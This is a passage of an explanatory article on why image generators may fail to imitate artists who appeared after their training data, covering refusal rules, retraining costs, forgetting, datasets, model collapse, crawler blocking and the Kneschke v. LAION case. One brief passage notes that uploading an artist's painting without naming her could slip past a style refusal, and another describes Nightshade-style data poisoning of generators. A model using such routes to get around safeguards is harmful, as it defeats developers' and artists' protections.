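Web search could make even the upload unnecessary. The same version has a "thinking" mode that can use live search results, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), but the company doesn't specify whether these include pictures. Google says Nano Banana 2 can find images on the web and use them as visual references while it generates. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* gives the example of a quetzal, a Central American bird. The newer Nano Banana 2.1 also uses Google Search.

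If such a search returned Pell's paintings, his name would work in a prompt however old the training data was. It's uncertain whether this happens in practice. Google's examples are animals and buildings, and The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the image search didn't work for people and was available only to developers. A filter might treat a search for a painter's work as a search for a person. The search could also return portraits of Pell, or other artists' work from the same exhibition.

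### Refusal and inability

A generator may also fail to imitate an artist because its developer has forbidden it to, as OpenAI did for living artists' styles in GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt named them, and said it was taking a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. OpenAI had announced the same rule for DALL-E 3 in 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

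The rule covers individuals. OpenAI told The Decoder that it permits "broader studio styles", such as that of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli (*OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*). When the journalists tried Ghibli requests, some went through and others produced a copyright warning. They suspected that the language model had produced the warnings without OpenAI intending it.

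It is unclear whether the rule still applies. In its documentation for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checks on the prompt, uploaded pictures and the finished image, but doesn't mention living artists. Its published tests cover areas such as sexual, violent and political content, with no category for artists' styles.

Suppose an image generator is set to block requests for the styles of living artists, and a user asks for a harbour in the style of Varden and another in the style of Pell, who are both alive. The generator blocks both requests, although the model may have learned only Varden's style. A user who concludes from the block that the model was trained on Pell's work could easily be wrong.

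Refusals can also be mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI's full set of safeguards blocked about 14% of the requests that its policies allowed when outside testers wrote difficult prompts. It blocked under 1% of allowed requests when the prompts resembled everyday use.

A generic picture is better evidence of inability, but it isn't proof, because a system may quietly remove the name from the prompt. The clearest test is to run a model with open weights on one's own computer, where the developer's external checks don't apply. If the prompt reaches the model unchanged and the name still has no effect, the model hasn't learned to connect the name with a style.

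The cutoff may also make refusals easier to evade. If a user uploads one of Varden's paintings without naming her, a model that knows her work could recognise it and refuse to copy the style. The same model could not tell that a painting was Pell's unless he had signed it legibly or the system searched the web.

Some companies restrict the use of artists' names without changing what any model does. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, forbids people who submit AI-generated pictures to its stock library from using artists' names in their prompts, titles or keywords. A picture that breaks this rule shows that some generator accepted the name, but not that the name had any effect.

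## What it costs to train on newer data

An adapter or a reference image gives one user one artist's style. For Joram Pell's name to work in anyone's prompt, the developer has to train the generator on newer pictures. There are three main ways to do this:

- train a new model from the start on all the pictures, old and new
- continue training the existing model on the new pictures only
- continue training it on new and old pictures mixed, which researchers call replay

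### Why retraining costs more every year

Suppose a developer collects the same number of new pictures each year, and training on one year's pictures costs $C$. The first model costs $C$. In the second year, a new model has two years' pictures to learn from and costs $2C$, and so on. After $T$ years, the developer has spent

$$C+2C+\dots+TC=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C$$

A developer who continues from the previous model can spend $C$ on each update, or $TC$ over $T$ updates. Seven yearly updates would then total $7C$ instead of $28C$.

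Replay, which mixes old pictures with new ones, doesn't have to cost more than training on new pictures alone. The mixture grows every year, but the developer can keep the number of training steps the same, because the model has already learned from the old pictures and needs only a little more training on them to retain what it learned.

Continued training saves a lot only for a developer who wants a current model every year. Training once, at the end of the seven years, also takes $7C$, and training in the fourth and seventh years takes $11C$.

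### Seven yearly updates of CLIP

Garg and colleagues, who worked out the crawl dates of CommonPool's pairs, used them to compare these methods in 2023. They put the pairs from 2014 to 2016 into one batch and then added a year at a time up to 2022, which made seven steps. They trained CLIP models, which match pictures to captions, and not image generators. These are the results at the largest scale, where the training pairs came from the full pool:

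| Method | Computation (10²⁰ operations) | ImageNet | Pairs from the newest year | Pairs from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new pairs only | 2.7 | 66.5% | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| Continue with replay | 2.7 | 71.6% | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Continue with replay and extra training | 3.5 | 72.8% | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Train from the start each year | 11 | 73.3% | not tested | not tested |

Training on new pairs alone kept models up to date with recent material, but these models did much worse than the others on earlier years. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current pictures, and nothing in the procedure preserves the model's performance on older ones.

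On ImageNet, the model trained with replay came within 2 percentage points of full retraining, using about a quarter of the computation. About 30% more computation closed most of the remaining gap. At the next scale down, replay was further behind, at 48.9% against 53.6% for full retraining, and needed about 50% more computation to reach 53.0%. Full retraining still took 2.7 times as much computation as this longer replay run.

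A developer might also train a new model from scratch every year, using only $C$ of computation each time. In the two smallest experiments, on pictures from Flickr and Reddit, models trained this way scored only 5.2% and 11.7% on ImageNet. Models trained with replay scored 29.3% and 32.2% with the same computation.

One argument for starting again is that a trained model can be hard to change. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Garg and colleagues got better results when they kept it as high in later updates as in the first. In a medium-sized experiment, cutting its maximum to a fifth in the later updates lowered the ImageNet score from 24.0% to 16.3%. Doubling it instead lowered the score to 10.1%.

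Replay also requires the developer to keep the old pictures, which data retention rules may not allow. Garg and colleagues therefore tried keeping only as many old pairs as new ones, divided equally among the past years. By the seventh year, this reduced the stored data from seven batches to two. At the second-largest scale, the ImageNet score fell only from 48.9% to 47.7%, and the score on earlier years fell from 62.1 to 60.9.

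If image generators behaved the same way, training a model only on new pictures would teach it Pell's style but make it worse at imitating Ilse Varden's, unless the new data still included enough of her work. Mixing in some of the old pictures would mostly prevent this, although scores averaged over the whole web could hide the loss of a single painter's style.

### Forgetting in image generators

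Unlike CLIP, a generator can lose variety when it forgets. It may still paint a recognisable Varden but return nearly the same harbour every time. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (a 2025 thesis) tested this by teaching Stable Diffusion five subjects one after another, including a dog, a toy and a cat. With ordinary fine-tuning, prompts for the dog increasingly produced whichever subject the model had learned last.

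In the thesis, storing compressed versions of the earlier pictures and mixing them into later training reduced the forgetting. Each compressed version, or latent, has 16,384 numbers (4 × 64 × 64), 1/48 of the 786,432 in a colour picture 512 pixels square. After training on all five subjects, the model scored 77.59% for likeness to the first, 14% better than the methods it was compared with. Choosing the stored pictures at random worked better than choosing those most similar to the current ones. Reversing the order of the subjects gave much the same pattern, so the forgetting depended mainly on how long ago the model had learned a subject.

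*T2I-ConBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of updating an image generator, including replay with 10% of the earlier pictures. No method was best at everything. Even training on all the tasks together, which researchers usually treat as the upper limit, did not succeed on every task. The models also had trouble combining things they had learned separately. A model that learns Pell's style in one update and a new kind of ferry in the next might fail to paint the ferry in his style.

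However, that comparison used photographs of four objects and pets, plus 6,690 pictures of animals and people made by another image generator, Flux. This data was not newer than the model in any useful sense, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn in stages, but not whether it can learn from a year of new web images.

If the old pictures are gone, the existing model can generate substitutes. DreamBooth does this on a small scale when it generates ordinary dogs to stop the model forgetting them. Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, point out that developers can lose access to old data through privacy or licensing limits, which makes full retraining impossible at any price. If $q$ is the distribution of pictures the old model learned and $q'$ that of the new ones, this kind of replay aims for

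$$\tilde q=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)q'$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the old distribution to keep. With $\lambda=0.9$, nine pictures in ten should resemble what the old model would have made.

Generating the substitutes takes many denoising steps, and errors accumulate across them. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that simple replay of this kind can damage the generator, because the denoising process drifts from one update to the next. Palma and colleagues instead stop the old model at a random point between noise and finished picture, and train the new model to match its estimate there. This halves the work on average, and it did better than earlier replay methods in tests where a model learned new categories of picture one after another.

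Generated substitutes may not preserve an artist's style. If the old generator imitates Varden poorly, the substitutes will too, and if nobody prompts it with her name, there won't be any in her style.

Another approach is to keep the original model unchanged and add adapters one at a time. *SeqLoRA* (2026) did this for four objects on SDXL. Generated pictures of each object had an average similarity of 0.67 to photographs of that object and 0.20 to photographs of the others, so the objects had not blended together. But four is far fewer than the number of artists who put their first work online in a typical year.

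Nobody seems to have published a version of Garg and colleagues' experiment that trains image generators on successive years of web pictures. Continuing to train a finished generator is not unusual. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, Stability AI trained the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 220,000 steps beyond 2.0, but on the same dataset, so the update added no newer pictures.

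### The price of one training run

The computing time needed for training has varied widely. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports Emad Mostaque's figure of 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for the first Stable Diffusion, or a little over three weeks on the 256 processors he mentioned. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had taken about a million hours. One large OpenCLIP model took 240,000 hours, according to Garg and colleagues, so a text encoder can take as much computing time to train as the generator that uses it.

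These are some reported figures for image generators:

| Model | Year | Computation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 150,000 A100 hours | $600,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 200,000 A100 hours | not given |
| MosaicML's version of Stable Diffusion 2 | 2023 | 6.8 days | under $50,000 |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 2024 | about 500 H100 hours | $1,890 |
| Z-Image | 2025 | 314,000 H800 hours | $628,000 |
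| Photoroom's 24-hour model | 2026 | 768 H200 hours | about $1,500 |

(The H100, H800 and H200 are newer and faster than the A100, so the hours aren't directly comparable.)

The price of training a model like Stable Diffusion 2 fell quickly. *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, by Patel, Yuen and colleagues, describes how MosaicML reproduced the Stable Diffusion 2 base model in under a week. In *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a generator for $1,890, while the cheapest comparable earlier approach cost $28,400. Their method is mainly to mix information between each picture's patches with a small network, then hide up to 75% of the patches from the main network during training. The main network then processes far fewer patches, but those it does process still carry some information about the rest.

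Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) combined several such shortcuts to train a generator in one day. The generator follows prompts well but sometimes gets anatomy and textures wrong, which Photoroom attributes to too little training and too little variety in the data. An earlier model in the series took just under ten days on the same number of processors, according to Photoroom's *We’re open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it*. At $2 per processor-hour, the price Photoroom used for the one-day model, that run would have cost about $15,000.

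The cheapest runs are a poor guide to the cost of teaching a model about new artists. Photoroom's one-day model learned only from synthetic pictures, and Sehwag and colleagues found that adding synthetic pictures to real ones considerably improved their results. If the generators that made those pictures couldn't imitate Pell, a model trained in 2026 can't learn his style from them.

Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) is a better guide because its developers trained only on real pictures and used a classifier to remove AI-generated ones. They worried that models trained on other models' output would accumulate errors, become more alike and learn little new. The $628,000 covers every stage of training at $2 per hour, but presumably not salaries, abandoned experiments, or the work of collecting, filtering and captioning the pictures.

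Training Z-Image cost $628,000, a small expense for a large company, and its developers report results close to those of leading commercial generators. Computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle to training one good generator on newer pictures. The expense still rules out most volunteers and small studios, and it may matter for the most advanced models, which Z-Image's developers say often take orders of magnitude more. At a hundred times Z-Image's cost, seven yearly retrainings on a growing dataset would come to about $1.8 billion, and seven continued updates to about $440 million.

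Retraining an image generator to imitate a single artist makes no economic sense. Ogbogu Kalu paid less than $2 to fine-tune a model on Hollie Mengert's illustrations. *World-To-Image* (2025) calls further training expensive and badly suited to subjects that appear suddenly, and instead uses an AI agent to search the web for reference pictures. A developer needs to retrain only to make thousands of new names work without fine-tuning or web searches.

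### Changing the text encoder

A developer who continues training an existing generator normally keeps its text encoder, even if the encoder was trained too early to have learned anything about Pell. Replacing it with a newer one is expensive because the denoiser has learned to use the old encoder's output.

A new text encoder sometimes produces embeddings of a different length from those the denoiser takes. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 768 numbers for each token, while the one in SDXL takes 2,048, according to *SeqLoRA*. Even if the lengths matched, a direction that stands for "misty" in one encoder's embeddings could stand for something unrelated in another's. The developer therefore has to retrain at least the parts of the denoiser that process the text embeddings. Stability AI trained all of Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch when it changed encoders.

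Z-Image's developers avoided part of the expense by taking the text encoder from Qwen3 and the autoencoder from Flux, and leaving both unchanged during training. Their $628,000 cost therefore doesn't include what other companies spent training those parts.

### Adapters and new base models

Adapters that users made for the old base model also don't work with a new one. For example, in the rank-4 LoRA for a matrix that receives 768 numbers per token, the matrix $A$ has 4 rows and 768 columns. The corresponding matrix in SDXL receives 2,048 numbers per token, so its adapter needs 2,048 columns, and the program can't add the old adapter to SDXL's matrix.

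Users may not notice that an adapter is incompatible with their model. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), which presents a tool for catching errors in image-generation workflows, describes a test of loading an SDXL style adapter into Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the adapter fails to attach, and the program still produces a picture of a cat, with the style weak or missing. A user could easily blame the adapter's training, or conclude that the model can't draw in that style.

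The usual solution is to train the adapter again, which is cheap for anyone who still has the pictures. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, note that the original pictures are often unavailable, and propose a way to transfer an adapter without them:

1. Find pairs of layers in the old and new models whose weights work in similar directions, with a similarity of at least 0.8.
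2. Split the adapter's changes into a part that lies along the directions the old layer already uses and a part that doesn't.
3. Rebuild both parts using the corresponding directions in the new layer.

They tested this by moving adapters for particular objects and animals from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it. Likeness to the subject was 0.352 with no adapter and 0.539 with one trained for SSD-1B. The transferred adapters reached 0.501, about 80% of the improvement gained by training one for SSD-1B. Copying the adapters into matching layers without rebuilding them gave 0.475, so the two models must have been very similar. Style adapters also transferred well between related models.

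An earlier method from the same researchers, *LoRA-X* (2025), works only with adapters trained in a restricted form. *DART* (2026) describes another method, X-Adapter, which trains extra layers to translate between an old model and its successor. *DART* also cautions that a transferred adapter can keep its mathematical structure but lose its effect on the pictures.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues report transferring adapters between a model and its close relatives, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions. This is a point in favour of continued training. A model trained on another year of pictures probably stays similar enough to its predecessor for most adapters to work or transfer, while a new model with a different design and encoder is probably too different.

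### Repeating the filters and tests

New pictures also need the same preparation as the old ones. Finding near-duplicates is now cheap. Z-Image's developers can search a billion pictures for them in about 8 hours on eight processors, for around $130 at their prices. Captioning takes more work, because they write five kinds of caption for each picture and give the captioning model background information so that it names people, places and events correctly. If that information includes the artist, the captions could keep a name that ordinary recaptioning would drop.

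The developers also look for subjects the model hasn't learned, and search their collections for pictures to correct its mistakes. For example, a model that doesn't know "squirrel fish" is a Chinese dish may combine a squirrel with a fish. To decide which subjects matter, the developers start from Wikipedia's articles, drop those that few other articles link to, and later add trending subjects and those that users often request. This list would probably leave out a little-known painter but might include one as popular in prompts as Greg Rutkowski.

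Safety filtering is harder to automate. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged about 3% of LAION-5B as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, and warned that automated filters let some harmful pictures through and reject some harmless ones. At that rate, a billion new pairs would include about 30 million flagged ones, far too many to check by hand. Both kinds of mistake can cause serious problems, and Stability AI ran into the second kind when its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 was too strict.

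After each update, the developer has to test the model's old abilities as well as the new ones, since forgetting can affect anything it once did well. Huang and colleagues used only part of a standard test of complicated prompts because running all of it after every update was too expensive. None of their tests covers artists' styles, so a developer who relied on them could add Pell's style, lose Varden's, and not find out until users complained.

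## What a newer crawl would contain and who may collect it

A developer with the money to retrain a generator still needs newer captioned pictures. Large companies collect their own and mostly keep them private, while researchers and small studios depend on open datasets. No open dataset of image-text pairs as large as LAION-5B seems to cover the web after 2022. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine vision and language, still uses LAION-5B as its example of an open dataset with billions of pairs.

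### Open datasets since LAION-5B

Common Crawl already publishes the raw material for a newer dataset. Its *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announces a snapshot of 2.1 billion pages, 626 million of them (about 30%) at addresses it had never visited. The metadata files, which LAION's method starts from, are 14.5 tebibytes compressed and would fit on one large hard disk. Downloading and filtering the images would take far more work.

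LAION has not published a new set of alt-text pairs from such snapshots. Its current list of releases, *Projects*, marks several subsets of LAION-5B as historical and directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B, which has the same nominal cutoff. Other researchers have paired the same old images with new captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), for instance, presents 19 million recaptioned images from Re-LAION-5B.

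LAION's big release of 2026 is a video dataset. *LAION-BVD* (2026) describes a search of every Common Crawl snapshot available as of March 2024, which found 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. Its makers downloaded 80 million of them. The dataset also includes 300 million still frames with captions, so it could contain a shot of Joram Pell's studio from 2023. However, a frame inside a video has no alt-text of its own, so its caption had to be written afterwards and probably wouldn't name the painter.

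MINT-1T (Awadalla and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a developer would need. It has 3.4 billion images, many of them from Common Crawl snapshots that run into 2024. It keeps whole documents, with the images in their places between the paragraphs, instead of pairing each image with its alt-text. It could therefore include a review of Pell's first exhibition, with his name two paragraphs above the painting. A generator that trains on pairs can't use such a document until someone works out which words belong to which picture.

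Some developers avoid copyright disputes by using only pictures that are free to use. CommonCanvas (Gokaslan and colleagues, 2023) relies on about 70 million Flickr pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. PD12M, which the company Spawning released in 2024, has about 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose owners have waived their rights.

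| Dataset | Released | Images | Newest material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B | 2024 | 5.5 billion | Probably late 2021 |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | 2022 |
| MINT-1T | 2024 | 3.4 billion, within documents | 2024 |
| LAION-BVD | 2026 | 300 million video frames | Links found by March 2024 |
| CommonCanvas | 2023 | About 70 million | 2014 |
| PD12M | 2024 | 12.4 million | Varies, but many of the works are old |

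Free collections hold little work by living artists because copyright lasts so long. In the EU, and for recent works in the United States, it generally runs until 70 years after the artist's death. If Ilse Varden dies in 2060, *Harbour at Dusk* will enter the public domain in 2131. She could release it sooner, but a painter who sells prints and licences has little reason to. CommonCanvas and PD12M also use captions written by a model, so even if a painter gave her work away, the captions might not include her name.

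### Imitations under the artist's name

A crawl from 2026 would contain pictures made by image generators, which LAION-5B's makers hardly had to consider. People often post these pictures with the prompt, which may name an artist. When it does, the new dataset pairs that artist's name with a picture the artist never made.

Greg Rutkowski told MIT Technology Review in September 2022, within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, that he had searched for his name to find one of his pieces and got pictures that carried his name but weren't his. He feared that in a year he wouldn't be able to find his own work online.

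His fear seems reasonable. About 93,000 prompts on Lexica named him. If people had reposted pictures from only 1% of those, with the prompts as alt-text, the web would have gained about 930 labelled imitations, more than the estimated 750 or so captions that name him in LAION-5B's aesthetic subset.

A CLIP filter would probably favour the imitations, because a caption made from the prompt should describe the picture better than a gallery caption such as "Untitled No. 4, Ilse Varden" does. Nobody seems to have measured this for artists' names.

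Pell could be worse off than Varden here. An imitation of Varden may resemble her work, but a prompt with Pell's name produces a generic harbour. If enough users post these harbours under his name, a later crawl will contain many pictures labelled "Joram Pell", and he would seem to have passed the imitation threshold if only the number of pictures were counted. A model trained on them would learn to associate his name with the average look of an older generator.

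### How many pictures online are generated

The share of generated pictures varies widely between websites. Yiluo Wei and Gareth Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, studied Pixiv, a large Japanese site for illustrators that allows AI-generated work. Their data covered 15.2 million posts and included 2.4 million generated images, about one for every six posts. Matatov and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 0.5% of image posts in Reddit art communities were openly AI-generated up to the end of 2023.

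Both figures depend on people saying that they used AI, so they are minimums. They are also old, and generators have since become much better and far more widely used. Neither covers the whole web, and there seems to be no reliable recent figure that does.

Developers can try to remove generated pictures with a classifier, as Z-Image's developers did. Suppose a new crawl finds 240 real paintings by Varden and 960 imitations under her name, and the classifier removes 95% of the imitations but also 5% of the real paintings. That leaves 228 real paintings and 48 imitations, so 17% of the pictures under her name are still not hers. The classifier might discard a larger share of real work by a digital painter whom generators often imitate than of Varden's oils, because the digital painter's pictures look like generated ones.

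### Model collapse and the reply to it

Researchers also worry about what happens when models repeatedly learn from other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, fine-tuned a fresh copy on that set, and repeated the process. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means better prediction of real text. Later models trained on generated text scored about 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

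When image generators are trained on the output of earlier ones, rare material disappears first. A model trained on few examples of something produces even fewer, so the next model has fewer still to learn from. For a painter with 240 pictures among billions, this loss matters more than the average quality of the output.

Image generators can deteriorate in similar ways. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues trained generators on pictures made by earlier generations and found that the results lost quality or variety unless each generation also received enough new real pictures. Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures of faces. Even small amounts of these pictures led to badly distorted results, and later training on real pictures didn't fully repair the model.

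The main reply is that these loops are unrealistic when each new generation of data replaces the last, because old pictures stay online beside the new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose each model has to learn one number, the average darkness of Varden's harbours, and that a batch of pictures gives it a random error $e$ with variance $v$. The first model learns from real paintings. Each later model learns only from pictures by the model before it, so it inherits the earlier error and adds its own:

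$$w_n=w_{n-1}+e_n$$

After $n$ generations, the variance of the error is $nv$, and it keeps growing. Now suppose that each model instead learns from every batch so far, including the real paintings. The newest batch is only $1/n$ of the data, so its error counts for only $1/n$ as much:

$$w_n=w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

The variance is then

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

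After ten generations it is $10v$ if each batch replaces the previous one, but about $1.55v$ if the batches accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data. They then trained language models, a diffusion model for molecules and a model of face photographs. Replacing the data made these models steadily worse, while keeping all of it prevented most or all of this decline.

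The reply is convincing on the general danger. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline in their image experiments, so keeping old data may not be enough in every case. But developers also keep getting new real pictures and can discard the worst generated ones. Sehwag and colleagues got better results by adding synthetic pictures to real ones.

However, neither the experiments nor the proof concerns individual artists. The remedy is available for Varden because LAION's old list records pictures of her work from before Stable Diffusion existed, and developers can keep using those that are still online. Pell started when generators were already popular, so there is no equally clean record of his work. Developers have to separate his paintings from the imitations, most easily by taking them from his own website or his gallery's.

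### Closing the door to crawlers

That website may not let a crawler in. The usual way to refuse is robots.txt, a small text file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. To keep out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, Pell's site would need two lines:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Common Crawl respected it, according to LAION, but the file protects a page only from the day its owner adds the lines. If Varden added them in 2024, her pages from 2014 to 2023 would still be in the older snapshots, whereas Pell could have blocked the crawler from his first day online. Blocking therefore makes a new dataset lean further towards artists who have been online longer.

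Websites began to block AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind popular collections of training text. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, one of these collections, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These figures are for text in 2024, so today's rate for images may be higher or lower. Blocking has since become more common. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's request outright, so its blocking doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation as robots.txt does.

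The best evidence for pictures comes from *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), which examined CommonPool. Of the samples from its 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. The terms didn't keep those pictures out, because CommonPool's software never read them.

Art platforms have their own tags for opting images out of AI training. After protests from its members in November 2022, DeviantArt made a "noai" tag the default for their pictures, and ArtStation introduced an optional tag. The download program img2dataset skips an image if the server sends such a tag with the file, unless the user turns off the check. It misses tags that appear only in the web page's code, because it requests only the image file.

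Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of blocking rates on art sites and other sites. DeviantArt's default suggests that large art platforms are more restrictive than most of the web, but artists' own sites may not be. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for ways to keep crawlers out. However, many of the artists didn't know about robots.txt or couldn't change it on the services that host their websites.

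Some artists allow crawlers to collect their work but alter the pictures first. Glaze makes a style harder for a model to learn. Nightshade, a program from the same laboratory, can alter a picture of a harbour, for example, so that a model learns to associate the word "harbour" with something else. Its developers reported in 2023 that fewer than 100 such pictures could spoil the model SDXL's response to a particular prompt. A model can learn a painter's name from few pictures, so a few altered ones should be enough to spoil its response to that name. But this protection may not last. In 2025, researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detected Nightshade's changes in 99.98% of cases and could remove much of their effect.

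### Kneschke v. LAION

Whether someone may build a newer dataset in Europe depends partly on a lawsuit over LAION-5B. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION for copying one of his photographs while building the dataset. These facts come from *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a Federal Court of Justice announcement that CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, published in English.

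In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website to check it against its description, as it did with every candidate image-text pair. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke wants an injunction against the copying, so the dispute is about the download and the check, not about what Stable Diffusion later learned from the photograph.

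LAION offered three defences, according to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2*: that the copy was only temporary, that the law allows text and data mining, and that the photographer had implicitly consented. Text and data mining means analysing works automatically to get information from them, such as patterns and correlations. German law has two exceptions for it:

- **Section 44b** lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable.
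- **Section 60d** lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research, and copyright owners can't opt out.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case on 27 September 2024, accepting that LAION had copied the photograph for research. It quickly rejected the argument about temporary copies because the copying was neither "transient or incidental" nor an essential part of a technical process, according to Wolters Kluwer's report from the hearing, *Machine readable or not?*. The court left open whether Section 44b also applied, though it leaned towards accepting the agency's opt-out, written in ordinary language, as valid, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025).

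Kneschke appealed to Hamburg's higher court, which ruled against him on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), says both exceptions protect LAION.

On Section 44b, the judges reasoned that whether a picture matches its description is information, and that LAION had copied the photograph to get that information. It therefore didn't matter whether training a generator later would also count as data mining. The judges also held that an agency can opt out for a photographer if he agrees, and that its statement doesn't have to mention data mining by name. The agency's statement failed only because it wasn't machine-readable. The court took this to mean that a machine must be able to both perceive and interpret the statement.

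Kneschke argued, in effect, that software able to match pictures with descriptions could also read a ban. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges thought that a program's ability to compare an image with its caption in 2021 didn't show that it could evaluate long terms of use.

The judges treated building a dataset as applied research under Section 60d because it is a methodical, verifiable process that aims at later knowledge. Companies can use LAION's table too, but the judges saw no sign that a company controlled LAION or had privileged access to its results. Critics of the exception find this too generous because a non-profit can do the copying while commercial developers get the benefit. The court answered that anyone who publishes research openly also makes it available to companies.

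### Why the date of a download matters in law

The Hamburg judges assessed the agency's statement by the technology available in 2021. A language model can now read a page of terms and report whether it prohibits automated access, so the same sentence that failed to protect Kneschke's photograph might protect a picture that a company downloads in 2026. Freshfields considers it unsettled what "machine-readable" will mean in future cases and advises copyright owners to use a truly machine-readable format such as robots.txt.

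Each new download also makes a new copy, so as Section 44b is worded, a company that downloads LAION-5B's images in 2026 would have to respect the reservations in force now, even though LAION recorded their addresses in 2021. Varden could therefore still affect later downloads by opting out today.

An opt-out can also be too narrow. In a Dutch case between media companies and a service that summarised their articles, the court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI bots was not a valid opt-out (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If Pell's site blocks only three companies' crawlers, a fourth company might be free to collect his pictures.

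If the Hamburg reasoning stands, a non-profit such as LAION could build a dataset from the web of 2026 and use pictures whose owners have opted out. It might still be unable to access those pictures, because the exception permits copying but doesn't require Common Crawl to ignore robots.txt or Cloudflare to let a crawler through.

Other courts may interpret the law differently. In November 2025 a Munich court decided a case, now under appeal, about a language model that had memorised protected texts. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Section 44b covers copies made to assemble training data, but not copies made in training the model. On that view, LAION could collect pictures that a company couldn't lawfully train on under the same exception.

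Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has taken a view more favourable to developers. On 3 November 2026, he gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the court's first about generative AI. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nobody had shown that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the general data-mining exception usually covers training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and doesn't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Such opinions aren't binding, but the court often follows them.

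### The hearing at the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke took his case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which reviews only questions of law. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) announced the hearing on the morning of 3 September 2026. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the judges as poised to send the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exemption.

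The news site Zeitgeistish reports in *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) that the Federal Court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026. That report is the only source for the date, since the court's announcement from May gives only the date of the hearing. The judges may also refer the case to the Court of Justice, which could delay their decision by well over a year. The Hungarian case reached that court in 2025 and is still waiting for a judgment.
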